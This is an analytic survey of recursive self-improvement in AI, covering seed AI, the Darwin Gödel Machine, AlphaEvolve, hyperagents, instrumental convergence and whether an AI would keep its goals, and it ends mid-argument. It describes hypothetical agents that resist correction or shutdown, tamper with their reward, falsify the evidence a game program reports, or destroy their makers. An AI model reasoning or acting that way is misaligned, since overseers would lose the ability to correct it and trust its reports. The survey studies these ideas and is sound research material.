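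This argument only requires the machine to equal humans, whereas Good's required it to surpass everybody at everything. But the premise that "humans can program better AIs" is true of very few humans. If an AGI is a machine that matches a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, it might know no more about training neural networks than a history teacher does. Morris and colleagues propose levels that require a general system to do well at most cognitive tasks, and AI research could be one of the exceptions.

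The words "in all respects" close that gap if they mean the AI also equals the best AI researchers. But most definitions of AGI require much less than that.

Building a modern AI system takes large teams and buildings full of chips, so a single AI with a researcher's talent might not be able to build one alone. However, software can be copied, and a company with enough computers to run ten thousand copies of such an AI would have the equivalent of a very large research department. The objection then depends on the cost of hardware, which can change.

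Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, made this objection when the hardware was much scarcer. He estimated that only the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that one of them working full time would produce roughly one ordinary human intelligence. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which looks wrong now that programming is one of the things language models do best.

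Hall didn't expect the hardware shortage to last. He calculated that if computers kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, the same AI would run 1,000 times as fast ten years later for the same money. It could read a book in a second and finish a college course, homework included, in ten minutes. But he distinguished speed from the ability to keep improving, since a student who is bad at algebra and works 1,000 times as fast may just make mistakes sooner.

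### Building an equal and improving without limit

Suppose people are just clever enough to build an AI as capable as themselves. That AI can then build another as capable as itself. As Hall pointed out, it doesn't follow that either AI can build a better one. Each new AI could be only as capable as the last, however many are built.

Barrett and Baum's first step seems to rule this out, because it says that humans can program *better* AIs. But so far people have only improved machines that were less capable than people overall. The chain would get past human level only if a machine were better than its maker, not just better than last year's machine.

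Hall asked whether a learner that reaches some level of ability can improve itself without limit, which he called "universality". One argument against it is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Another is that humans learn fast in childhood and then level off. A third is that any useful learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others. The more strongly it does so, the faster it learns, but the more likely it is to get stuck on an explanation that is good but not the best.

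On the other side, Hall pointed to evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds. By the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped producing anything new after single-celled life.

Hall was most persuaded by the example of science. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die. The scientific community outlives them, and it can abandon a way of thinking when someone like Alfred Wegener, who proposed that the continents move, turns out to be right. Hall saw no upper limit to what such a community could learn. He argued that if people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them, so human-level intelligence is enough for self-improvement after all.

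This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that science hasn't stopped yet. Science has also grown partly because many more people do it. Copies of one AI would make an unusual community because they would all have the same blind spots. If the original can't see that continents move, ten thousand copies won't either. Developers would have to make the copies differ to avoid this problem.

Hall thought there would have to be a community of AIs at the level of research scientists before self-improvement could compound without limit. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than other writers feared.

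### An AGI that stays as it is

An AGI might be able to improve itself but never do it. Yudkowsky has discussed the idea of deliberately building a capable agent that does not improve itself. It could design a bridge or run a laboratory, but it would not modify its own algorithms.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that learning and competence go together in people but are easily separated in software. Developers already separate them when they train a system, freeze it and release it, and the released version can keep working without changing. Drexler compares this to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories. She might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and people would still consider her intelligent.

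Voss's definition of AGI requires continual learning, so it excludes a completely frozen system. But a system can learn that a customer has moved house without changing how it learns, so even under this definition, an AGI doesn't have to redesign itself.

Stopping such an agent from building another AI would be harder. An AGI that can program could write a better AI without changing its own code, so a rule against self-improvement would do very little unless it also covered successors.

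### Starting with less than general intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) says that self-modifying systems "without general intelligence" can start an open-ended build-up of complexity, which seems to mean that self-improvement does not require general intelligence.

But the line comes from a table of assumptions for designers to plan around. Yudkowsky explains the table with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that a machine needs nearly human intelligence before its self-improvement can take off, while a cautious safety designer assumes that it needs much less. The designer's assumption is a precaution and is not evidence that a narrow program could do this.

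In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky expected a successful project to begin with a feeble but general mind. He had worried in 2001 about starting with a system that was too stupid, because he wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training could give it structures that would survive its rise past human level.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a self-improving AI that really is narrow. Barrett and Baum, who call it a *self-improvement specialist*, report that it would be worse than people at most things but unusually good at programming and AI research.

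An AI that specialises in AI research but lacks general intelligence is easy to imagine, because so much of that research happens inside computers. A researcher changes some code, runs it and checks a measured result. This doesn't require a body, a sense of humour or everyday knowledge such as how to cook.

Other parts of the work are harder to separate from general knowledge. One is deciding which score is worth raising. To improve a translation program, for example, a researcher has to know what makes a translation bad. She also has to be suspicious when a result is too good, which often takes knowledge from outside the experiment. A specialist that is excellent at raising a score might therefore still be poor at deciding which score to raise.

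A program that was good enough at AI research might also not stay a specialist, because it could give itself modules for law and cookery. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and by that standard a fully successful specialist would be generally intelligent before it had learned any law. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would still score badly until the modules were finished. So people who agree about what the machine can do may still disagree about whether the self-improvement began with a narrow AI.

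Barrett and Baum list the specialist among several kinds of seed AI:

| Kind of seed AI | What it is | General at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | About as intelligent as humans in all respects, or more so | Yes |
| Self-improvement specialist | Below humans at most things but talented at AI research | No |
| Neuromorphic AI | A design based partly on the human brain | Depends on the design |
| Whole brain emulation | A software copy of an entire human brain | As general as the person copied |
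| Other | Anything that doesn't fit the rest | Unknown |

In their model, any one of these routes is enough to produce a seed AI, so proving that narrow specialists are impossible would rule out only one of them.

The list sorts machines by how people would build them, which doesn't always tell us whether they could improve themselves. To make a whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to build a digital model of it, then run the model. Barrett and Baum reason that since human brains can design AIs, an emulated brain presumably could too. But that depends on whose brain is emulated. An emulated baker, for example, would first have to study for years, although faster hardware could shorten the wait.

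### Eurisko and the "bootstrap fallacy"

People have been trying to build self-improving programs since the field of AI began. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the field's founding event, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics to study. Half a century later, Hall reported that the attempts had failed so consistently that some researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a machine could keep improving itself indefinitely.

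The best-known attempt was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 as a successor to his earlier program AM. Eurisko used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, and could change them, including those it used to find new heuristics. It rated them by how useful they seemed and favoured the better ones. Hall thought AM and Eurisko came closer than anything else to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Both appeared to work well for a time and then "ran out of steam".

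Hall blamed a limit of trial-and-error search, which also affected later programs that evolved code by random variation. If a program can choose from ten instructions, there are 1,000 possible changes three instructions long and a billion nine instructions long. Nearly all of the billion are useless, so a program that searches by trial and error will find the good short changes and then spend most of its time on longer ones that don't help.

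Language models have loosened this limit because they have learned from an enormous amount of human code, so the changes they suggest are usually ones a programmer might make. Most of those changes still don't help, but helpful ones are no longer as rare as one in a billion.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model in this way. Where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before it changed anything, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let their system try changes and see what happened. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed the introspection threshold.)

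They began with a simple coding agent. It consisted of a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. It picked an agent from an archive, usually one that had scored well and had few working descendants.
2. That agent studied the records of its own test attempts and proposed a new feature for itself.
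3. It edited its own scaffold to add the feature, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent tried to solve a set of programming tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it did well.
5. The new agent joined the archive if it still worked and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The tests came from two collections of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot collection, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, although those tests used a different language model, o3-mini.

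The changes were ones a sensible programmer might make. The original editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, so the system added the ability to view specific lines and replace specific pieces of text. It also started making several attempts at a problem and having a language model choose the best one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the system was getting better at improving itself by running a second version in which the original agent made all the changes. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving, which suggests that the later agents were better at producing new agents, and this is recursive self-improvement, at least on a small scale.

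The archive also mattered because it let the system return to older agents and try something different. In a version that kept only the latest working agent, a single bad change made every later improvement harder. The ancestors of the full system's best SWE-bench agent included two that were worse than their own parents. Hall admired something similar in science, where an idea that looks like a failure can be valuable to somebody later.

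The improvements also carried over to other language models. With o3-mini, the original scaffold scored 23% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 33%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. Agents that had developed on one collection of problems also did better than the original agent on the other.

However, the system couldn't alter the language model, the rules for choosing parents or the tests. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of money, and the result still fell short of the best commercial systems. The experiment ended after 80 rounds, as planned, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer run would have kept improving. They also note that SWE-bench problems are probably in the training data of language models, which makes those scores somewhat harder to trust.

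The choice of programming was essential because the system improved itself by writing code, and its tests measured how well it wrote code. Getting better at the tests therefore made it better at self-improvement. Few other skills work like this. For example, a chess engine doesn't become better at writing chess engines by improving at chess. If a narrow AI can improve itself recursively, programming and AI research are the obvious specialities for it.

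### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a similar loop but doesn't improve itself. A person gives it a description of a problem, a first attempt at a program that solves it, and an *evaluator*, which is software that scores solutions. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, language models then suggest changes, and the system runs and scores the new programs and adds the best correct ones to the pool it draws on in the next round.

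AlphaEvolve has produced new results in mathematics and computer science. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions one about the travelling salesman problem, the famously hard task of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers used AlphaEvolve to help show that, for one version of the problem, even finding a route within a certain margin of the shortest is hard.

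AlphaEvolve is broad in that it can work on any problem for which someone can write an evaluator, but it depends on a person to do so. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system towards valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing early results.

A system specialized in self-improvement would be most limited by its lack of general knowledge when its evaluator omits a requirement. This can happen even in a task as simple as planning delivery routes. If the evaluator rewards short routes but doesn't check that the vans return, the system will find a short route that leaves them miles away. A person would see the problem at once, because a person knows what delivery vans are for.

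AlphaEvolve's work can still benefit AlphaEvolve itself. Engineers have used it to speed up the software that trains Gemini, the language model it relies on. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that this had cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Savings like that could help produce a better model, and so a better AlphaEvolve. But people have to choose the problem, train the new model and install it.

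### Systems that change how they improve

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine include the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that bears most directly on generality. The paper points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed, handwritten procedure for choosing what each agent should improve next. The procedure suited programming but would be little use elsewhere. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't necessarily become better at rewriting its own code.

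A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other proposes changes to the program. Since both are in the same program, the second part can also rewrite itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried this on programming, where it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also tried two very different tasks. In one, the system had to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward formula to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method five times, and the middle scores on new test problems were as follows:

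| Method | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the improvement was just learning that format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version was too small to be statistically reliable. The main advantage of hyperagents was that nobody had to adapt them by hand.

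In the robot experiments, the system wrote formulas during development that taught the robot to walk forwards. In the final test, it had to write one that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. The hand-adapted version often wrote formulas that only made the robot stand up tall, while the hyperagents almost always taught it to jump.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether skill at improvement transfers between subjects. They had hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics improve a system for grading answers to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept the part that makes changes fixed to measure how good it already was. After 50 rounds, the untrained version had a median score of zero, while the transferred hyperagents had produced much better graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes, rather than the part that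 had learned to review papers.

The hyperagents had invented, among other things, a lasting memory and a way to track how well each version performed. Both are useful in almost any kind of research, so a system can apparently become better at improving things in general without first becoming good at everything.

People still chose the tasks and tests, and the language models didn't change. In the main experiments, the method of choosing parents didn't change either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

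### Narrow jobs and broad models

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a narrow task, but each of its ideas comes from a language model trained on text about many subjects besides programming. AlphaEvolve and hyperagents also get their ideas from such models, so none of these systems proves that a narrow AI can improve itself.

None of these experiments shows how much that breadth matters. A cleaner test would be to run the same loop with a model trained only on computer code and compare the results. Eurisko is very weak evidence either way, because it had no broad model and stalled, but it also ran on the computers of 1980.

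The experiments do show that a system can get better at improving itself, for a while, without anything like full general intelligence. The agents in these loops can't choose worthwhile research goals or tell when a test has stopped measuring the right thing. They made progress because people had already chosen the goals and checked that the tests measured the right things.

Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic in the introspection preprint. They argue that even the most sophisticated systems still depend on outside tests and standards that people design, and that no system in practical use has convincingly reached the highest of Yampolskiy's levels. Hyperagents meet part of Yampolskiy's description because they can replace their method of improvement, but they haven't shown the other part, that the gains keep growing instead of fading.

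The preprint also describes *model collapse*, in which models can gradually lose variety and get worse when developers train each new one on text that earlier models wrote. These experiments avoided that danger because they left the language model unchanged. A self-improving system that could retrain its own language model could improve far more than one that can only edit its scaffold, but it would also need good data from another source.

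### When a company and its models form the loop

Drexler thought it was a mistake to look for one machine that improves itself. AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a machine that can do everything. He argued as follows:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up human tasks step by step.
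2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up AI research, including the research that produces further advances.

The research process as a whole would improve recursively, but each program in it could stay unchanged while helping to build the next one. As Drexler put it, "stable systems build stable systems". Such a process might eventually produce an AGI that transforms itself, but it would not need one.

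He also thought this would work better than self-modification. A self-driving car that rewrote its own software could learn only from its own journeys, while a central laboratory can collect data from millions of miles of driving, build and test a better version, and send it to every car. Putting all of AI research inside a single agent would add the problem of building the agent without making the research any simpler.

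The weak point in Drexler's argument is its first assumption, that AI would come to automate all human tasks. The rest follows quite easily. Those tasks include deciding what the laboratory should do next, and a program that takes over that decision may need much of the broad judgement that Drexler hoped to divide among separate tools. In 2019 he expected human insight to remain necessary for some time, both for fundamental innovations and for choosing where to search for them.

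In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities.

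These are large changes if the figures are right, but the share of research that AI does isn't the same as the speed of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 74 days, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would take 10 days, and at 99% only one. Most of the acceleration comes at the very end, when people have almost nothing left to do. (The calculation leaves out extra experiments that people would never have had time for, and it also ignores the wait for chips to run them on.)

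Faster research doesn't necessarily sustain itself either. As with the compiler that ran on its own code, each gain may lead to a smaller one until progress stops. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is happening, because AI companies also keep buying chips and hiring people, which would improve their models for a while even if the models contributed nothing to the research.

Whether a company and its models together count as a seed AI depends partly on the definition. LessWrong's definition excludes them because people take part. AISafety.info's definition is looser, and a model skilled enough at AI programming might satisfy it even while people were still involved.

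But if the company itself counts as a seed AI, the term loses most of its use. It would also cover chip manufacturers, which have used computers to design better computers for decades and are not usually called seed AIs.

A more useful test is to ask what each system would do if everyone at the company left for good. The Darwin Gödel Machine would keep producing new versions of itself until it reached its eightieth round. AlphaEvolve would find better solutions to its assigned problem, but it wouldn't produce a better version of itself. OpenAI's research intern would presumably finish its assignments and stop until someone assigned it more.

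If a company's AI systems build its next model without human help, and that model then begins work on its successor, the company has built a seed AI. The seed AI may be several programs working together. One system might invent the training methods, a second prepare the data and a third run the tests, without any of them ever changing its own code.

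## Whether an AI with goals would want to improve itself

An AI that could build a better version of itself might still leave the job alone. People who could afford a bigger house often stay where they are, because moving is expensive and they like the street. But many writers on AI risk expect a capable system with a goal to take the opportunity, and their argument is simple:

1. The system has a final goal.
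2. Greater ability would help it achieve almost any final goal.
3. It can become more able and still keep the goal it has now.
4. So it will try to improve itself.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave a well-known argument that an AI with goals would want to improve itself. A system that looks ahead will notice that it can alter its own software or hardware. Many alterations would harm it, but a good one would help it for the rest of its existence. The system therefore has a strong reason to look for good alterations, and to study itself so that it can recognise them.

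In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made self-improvement part of a broader claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for nearly any final goal. The five he discussed are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even if intelligence doesn't determine a system's final goal, greater intelligence could help both a machine that counts sand and a machine that makes paperclips.

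Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Most people, for example, fill in their tax returns because not doing so would interfere with other things they want, though hardly anyone feels an urge to do it.

### What an improvement costs

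The first premise excludes many systems. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no use for an improvement that would be ready next week. Omohundro's reasoning relies on benefits that build up over a system's whole future, so it applies best to a system with a lasting goal.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because an improvement can help and still not be worth making. Suppose an agent has to sort as many records as it can before a deadline, and it could spend three hours writing a program that would double its speed. With eight hours left, it should write the program, because it would then sort as many records in the remaining five hours as it would have sorted in ten without the program. With five hours left, it should start sorting right away. Writing the program increases the number of records sorted only if the agent has more than six hours.

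Bostrom gives several other reasons why an agent might not want to be more intelligent. An agent that can consult reliable experts may not need to know much itself. It may also gain nothing from some kinds of rationality. For example, if a gambler thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, a bookmaker can sell him a pair of bets that loses money whether or not it rains. An agent that never bets would not need to correct this inconsistency.

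The sea squirt even gives up intelligence once it no longer needs it. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom's clearest case for self-improvement is an agent with an almost unlimited goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Most agents are not in that position, but one that was would value extra intelligence enormously, because being first would let it shape the future as it liked.

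Even an AI with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. When it has finished, it could check the number repeatedly and gather more resources for further checks. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will carry on as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Such an agent might improve its own eyesight and arithmetic for the same reason. But the benefit would be tiny, so a small drawback or risk would deter it.

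### Whether the agent would keep its goal

The third premise combines two claims: that the agent would want to keep its goal, and that it could.

In a common illustration of the first claim, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he cares now about people staying alive and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Bostrom argues that agents generally have the same reason to protect their final goals. They would still often change their instrumental goals, as a driver changes route when a road is closed.

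He lists four situations in which an agent might change a final goal on purpose:

- *To win trust.* Others may refuse to deal with an agent that could break its word. It might therefore adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let them verify that it has done so.
- *To please or annoy others.* They may care what its goals are.
- *Because it wants different goals.* An agent might have the goal of becoming compassionate.
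- *To save space.* A part of its goal that will almost never matter may not be worth storing.

People also make choices that they know will change what they value. A couple who don't particularly like children may still decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake.

An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) questions the first of these cases. It suggests that an agent that changed its goals to win partners would really be keeping its old goals and hiding them. That seems right if the partners can see only its behaviour, but pretence won't be enough if they can inspect its code, and the agent may have to actually change its goals. The article also objects more generally that Bostrom's other arguments seem to rely on stable final goals, and that they lose some of their force if agents can change those goals whenever it suits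 them.

### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically when an agent would keep its goal. In their model, as in the Gödel machine, the goal is a utility function. At every step, the agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will use from then on, which can be the one it already has.

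Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a computer. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its utility function equals the reward. Then it discovers a bug. If it types a certain command, the computer will replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1, however it plays.

Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action:

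value of an action = expected u(what happens next) + γ × value of everything after that

Here u is a utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. The formula leaves two things open. The agent could use either its present utility function or its future one for u, and in predicting "everything after that" it may or may not allow for the way a change would affect its own choices. Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

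- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its changed self would do.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let γ be 0.9, so that a steady reward of r per move adds up to r + 0.9r + 0.81r and so on, or 10r. If the agent plays properly, it earns an average of 0.5 per move. If it types the command, every move will seem perfect to it, so it will play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by the original scoring. Counting from the next move, the three agents compare the options as follows:

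| Agent | Playing on | Typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent tampers with its goal. Afterwards it may not care what happens to it, but in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it very hard to switch off. The ignorant agent doesn't want to tamper with its goal, but it also has no reason to be careful, and might damage its own circuits without understanding why that matters.

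Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent chooses optimally at the start, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. The agent therefore keeps its goal, though it can still change itself in harmless ways, such as making its code faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that an agent has at least one optimal way to behave that leaves it unmodified. The newer proof covers every optimal way a realistic agent could behave.

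An intelligent agent will preserve its goal only if it can foresee what modifying itself would do and judges the result by the goal it has now. Everitt and colleagues warn that a design that simply maximises its score at each moment, as in *reinforcement learning* (training by reward), gives the agent an incentive to tamper.

The proof also doesn't show that a realistic agent would improve itself, though it supports the claim that an agent might want to keep its goal. The agent in the model already makes perfect decisions, so it couldn't gain anything by becoming cleverer.

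The chess agent could also cheat by rewriting the chess program to always report a win. Its utility function would stay the same and only the evidence would be false, so the proof doesn't rule this out.

An agent that keeps its original goal can also be a problem for its designers. If they made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant it to learn gradually what people value, it may switch off the learning to protect the values it started with. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar things usually lowers its expected score, and then it might never discover that it is wrong about the world.

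### Agents that make mistakes

A perfect agent can safely modify itself in this model, but real agents make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices are only nearly optimal. In the worst case, the ability to self-modify makes such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially over time.

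The cause is the discount γ. With γ at 0.9, losing one point 44 steps from now counts as losing only about 0.01 of a point today. An agent that is careless about hundredths of a point might therefore accept a change to itself that loses it a full point later. With γ at 0.8, the same can happen with a loss 21 steps away. An agent that can't modify itself may occasionally waste a hundredth of a point, but it can't make itself permanently worse by carelessly accepting such a change.

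An agent that knows it makes mistakes has a reason not to change its own code, because a mistake could damage the abilities it would need to notice and correct the error. This complicates the standard argument that an AI with goals would want to improve itself in order to achieve them better.

An AI may also be unable to judge in advance the result of improving itself. Creighton (2019), in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, about how this problem affects human designers. They would like an AI to build a more capable AI, but nobody could directly check the new AI's safety beforehand, so they would have to trust the first AI's reasoning about it. The first AI has much the same difficulty, because it would have to predict the behaviour of something more capable than itself.

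Kumar didn't think designers could avoid this by allowing only safe upgrades, such as extra memory or a faster processor. He thought separating safe changes from unsafe ones would take such a deep understanding of self-improvement that it would probably solve the whole problem.

### An AI that can't control its helpers

An AI may be better off without a more powerful system if it can't rely on that system to share its goal. Gans (2018) made this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In the model, a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips starts out with no power. It could make far more paperclips by seizing other people's resources, but to do that it would have to switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power.

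The helper AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI, have different interests, and want more resources than the paperclip AI has, so it would take everything, and the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least a few without the helper, so it never switches the helper on.

In Gans's model, the AI would still accept some improvements. It would switch on a second AI that only does research, because that AI has no power to take anything. The research AI wouldn't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason as its maker. The paperclip AI would become very good at making paperclips, but it would have to buy its metal rather than take it.

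Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, identifies two strong assumptions in this model:

- The AI can improve itself only by creating a separate, narrower AI that specialises in gaining power.
- It can't align that AI with its own goal.

Gans discussed objections to both. The paperclip AI might try to align its helper by giving it the goal of fetching resources for paperclips. But Gans argued that the helper could never be sure it had fetched enough, so it would keep gathering power and use up resources that could have become paperclips. He had no such answer for an AI that improves as a single system and can commit its future self to its original goal. His result fails in that case and the danger remains, so he suggested that researchers concentrate on this possibility.

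The distinction between research and power is also doubtful. An AI that has learned to write flawless software or irresistible letters has gained both. If the research AI could become dangerous in this way, the paperclip AI would have to give up research too, or accept a risk that isn't in Gans's model.

### Why a successor might threaten its maker

Salib, a law professor, tried to reach a similar conclusion without either assumption. The usual case that advanced AI threatens people rests on the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. None of these depends on who builds the system. Salib therefore argues that a more capable AI would threaten an AI that built it, just as it would threaten people. (He says that he uses words like "fear" as metaphors. He means only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.)

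In his first example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the computers that the old one runs on, and when the old one tries to interfere, the new one destroys it.

Salib thinks the obvious solution, giving the successor the same goal, could fail in two ways. One is that the goal may refer to the system itself. Developers usually have to reward an AI for what it does, since rewarding it whenever anybody in the world makes a paperclip would teach it very little. So it may learn to value the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with an exact copy of that goal would value the paperclips that the successor makes, and the two would compete for metal.

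The other is that the AI's real goal may differ from its training objective. Salib imagines that engineers reward an AI for making paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal. The AI trains a successor with the same reward formula, and the successor finds that it can make more paperclips by casting them in moulds. This is an improvement by the formula but a disaster for the first AI, because casting involves no bending.

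Salib supports this with a real experiment in which a program earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world. It used up one key for each chest, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. (GPT-OSS-20B went after useless keys in a similar way in the maze experiments.)

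The AI that values bending can't easily copy that value into its successor, because the value is spread across billions of weights. It would first have to work out what those weights mean, which is also one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI.

Salib, posting as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argued that an AI faces the same risk if it modifies itself instead of building a separate successor. If the modified AI no longer had the old goal, it wouldn't want to change back.

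Salib makes a good case that a successor could betray its maker, but he has much less evidence about how often it would. The program with the keys was trained once and then put in a new situation, whereas an AI that improves itself might retrain a copy only slightly, test it, and find that it behaves almost exactly as before.

### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would hold back depends, in Salib's view, on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. He considers every order in which it could gain them:

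| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves immediately and never pauses | High |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can improve itself safely | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can improve itself safely | Low |
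| Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He expects AI to see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last, because he thinks each step is harder than the one before. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned.

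People fit the same pattern. Almost anyone can understand the danger (Salib cites *Terminator 2*), only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the risk, including the risk to other AIs, but in 2024 it didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

Salib therefore predicts that when AI reaches roughly human level, progress will level off for a time if the AIs can influence it, because they will be clever enough to see the risk but not to remove it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

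Salib also argues that some of the dangerous orders are less worrying than they look. If AIs were likely to solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be the easier problem, and people would probably solve it soon as well. If AIs were likely to solve it before they saw the risk, alignment would have to happen almost by itself. The exception is a world where AIs are likely to be able to improve themselves before they see any risk, which he rates as moderately or highly dangerous.

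The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example of that exception, since it improved its own scaffold without having to understand that a successor might have different goals. Salib foresaw that people might use narrow systems that lack this understanding to improve AI, and he called this a serious danger. But he doesn't count it as self-improvement, because he is answering Omohundro's argument about agents that improve themselves to reach their own goals. That is fair in a reply, but it means his forecast of a plateau leaves out one of the more likely ways for progress to continue.

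An AI might also see the risk in improving itself and accept it if it had enough to gain. Salib compares such an AI to the people who build AI, many of whom say that it might kill everyone and build it anyway.

### How much risk is worth taking

We can use a simple case with invented numbers to calculate how sure an AI needs to be that a successor would share its goal. If the AI stays as it is, it will achieve 10 units of whatever it wants. If it builds a successor, the result will be 100 units if the successor shares its goal and 0 if it doesn't.

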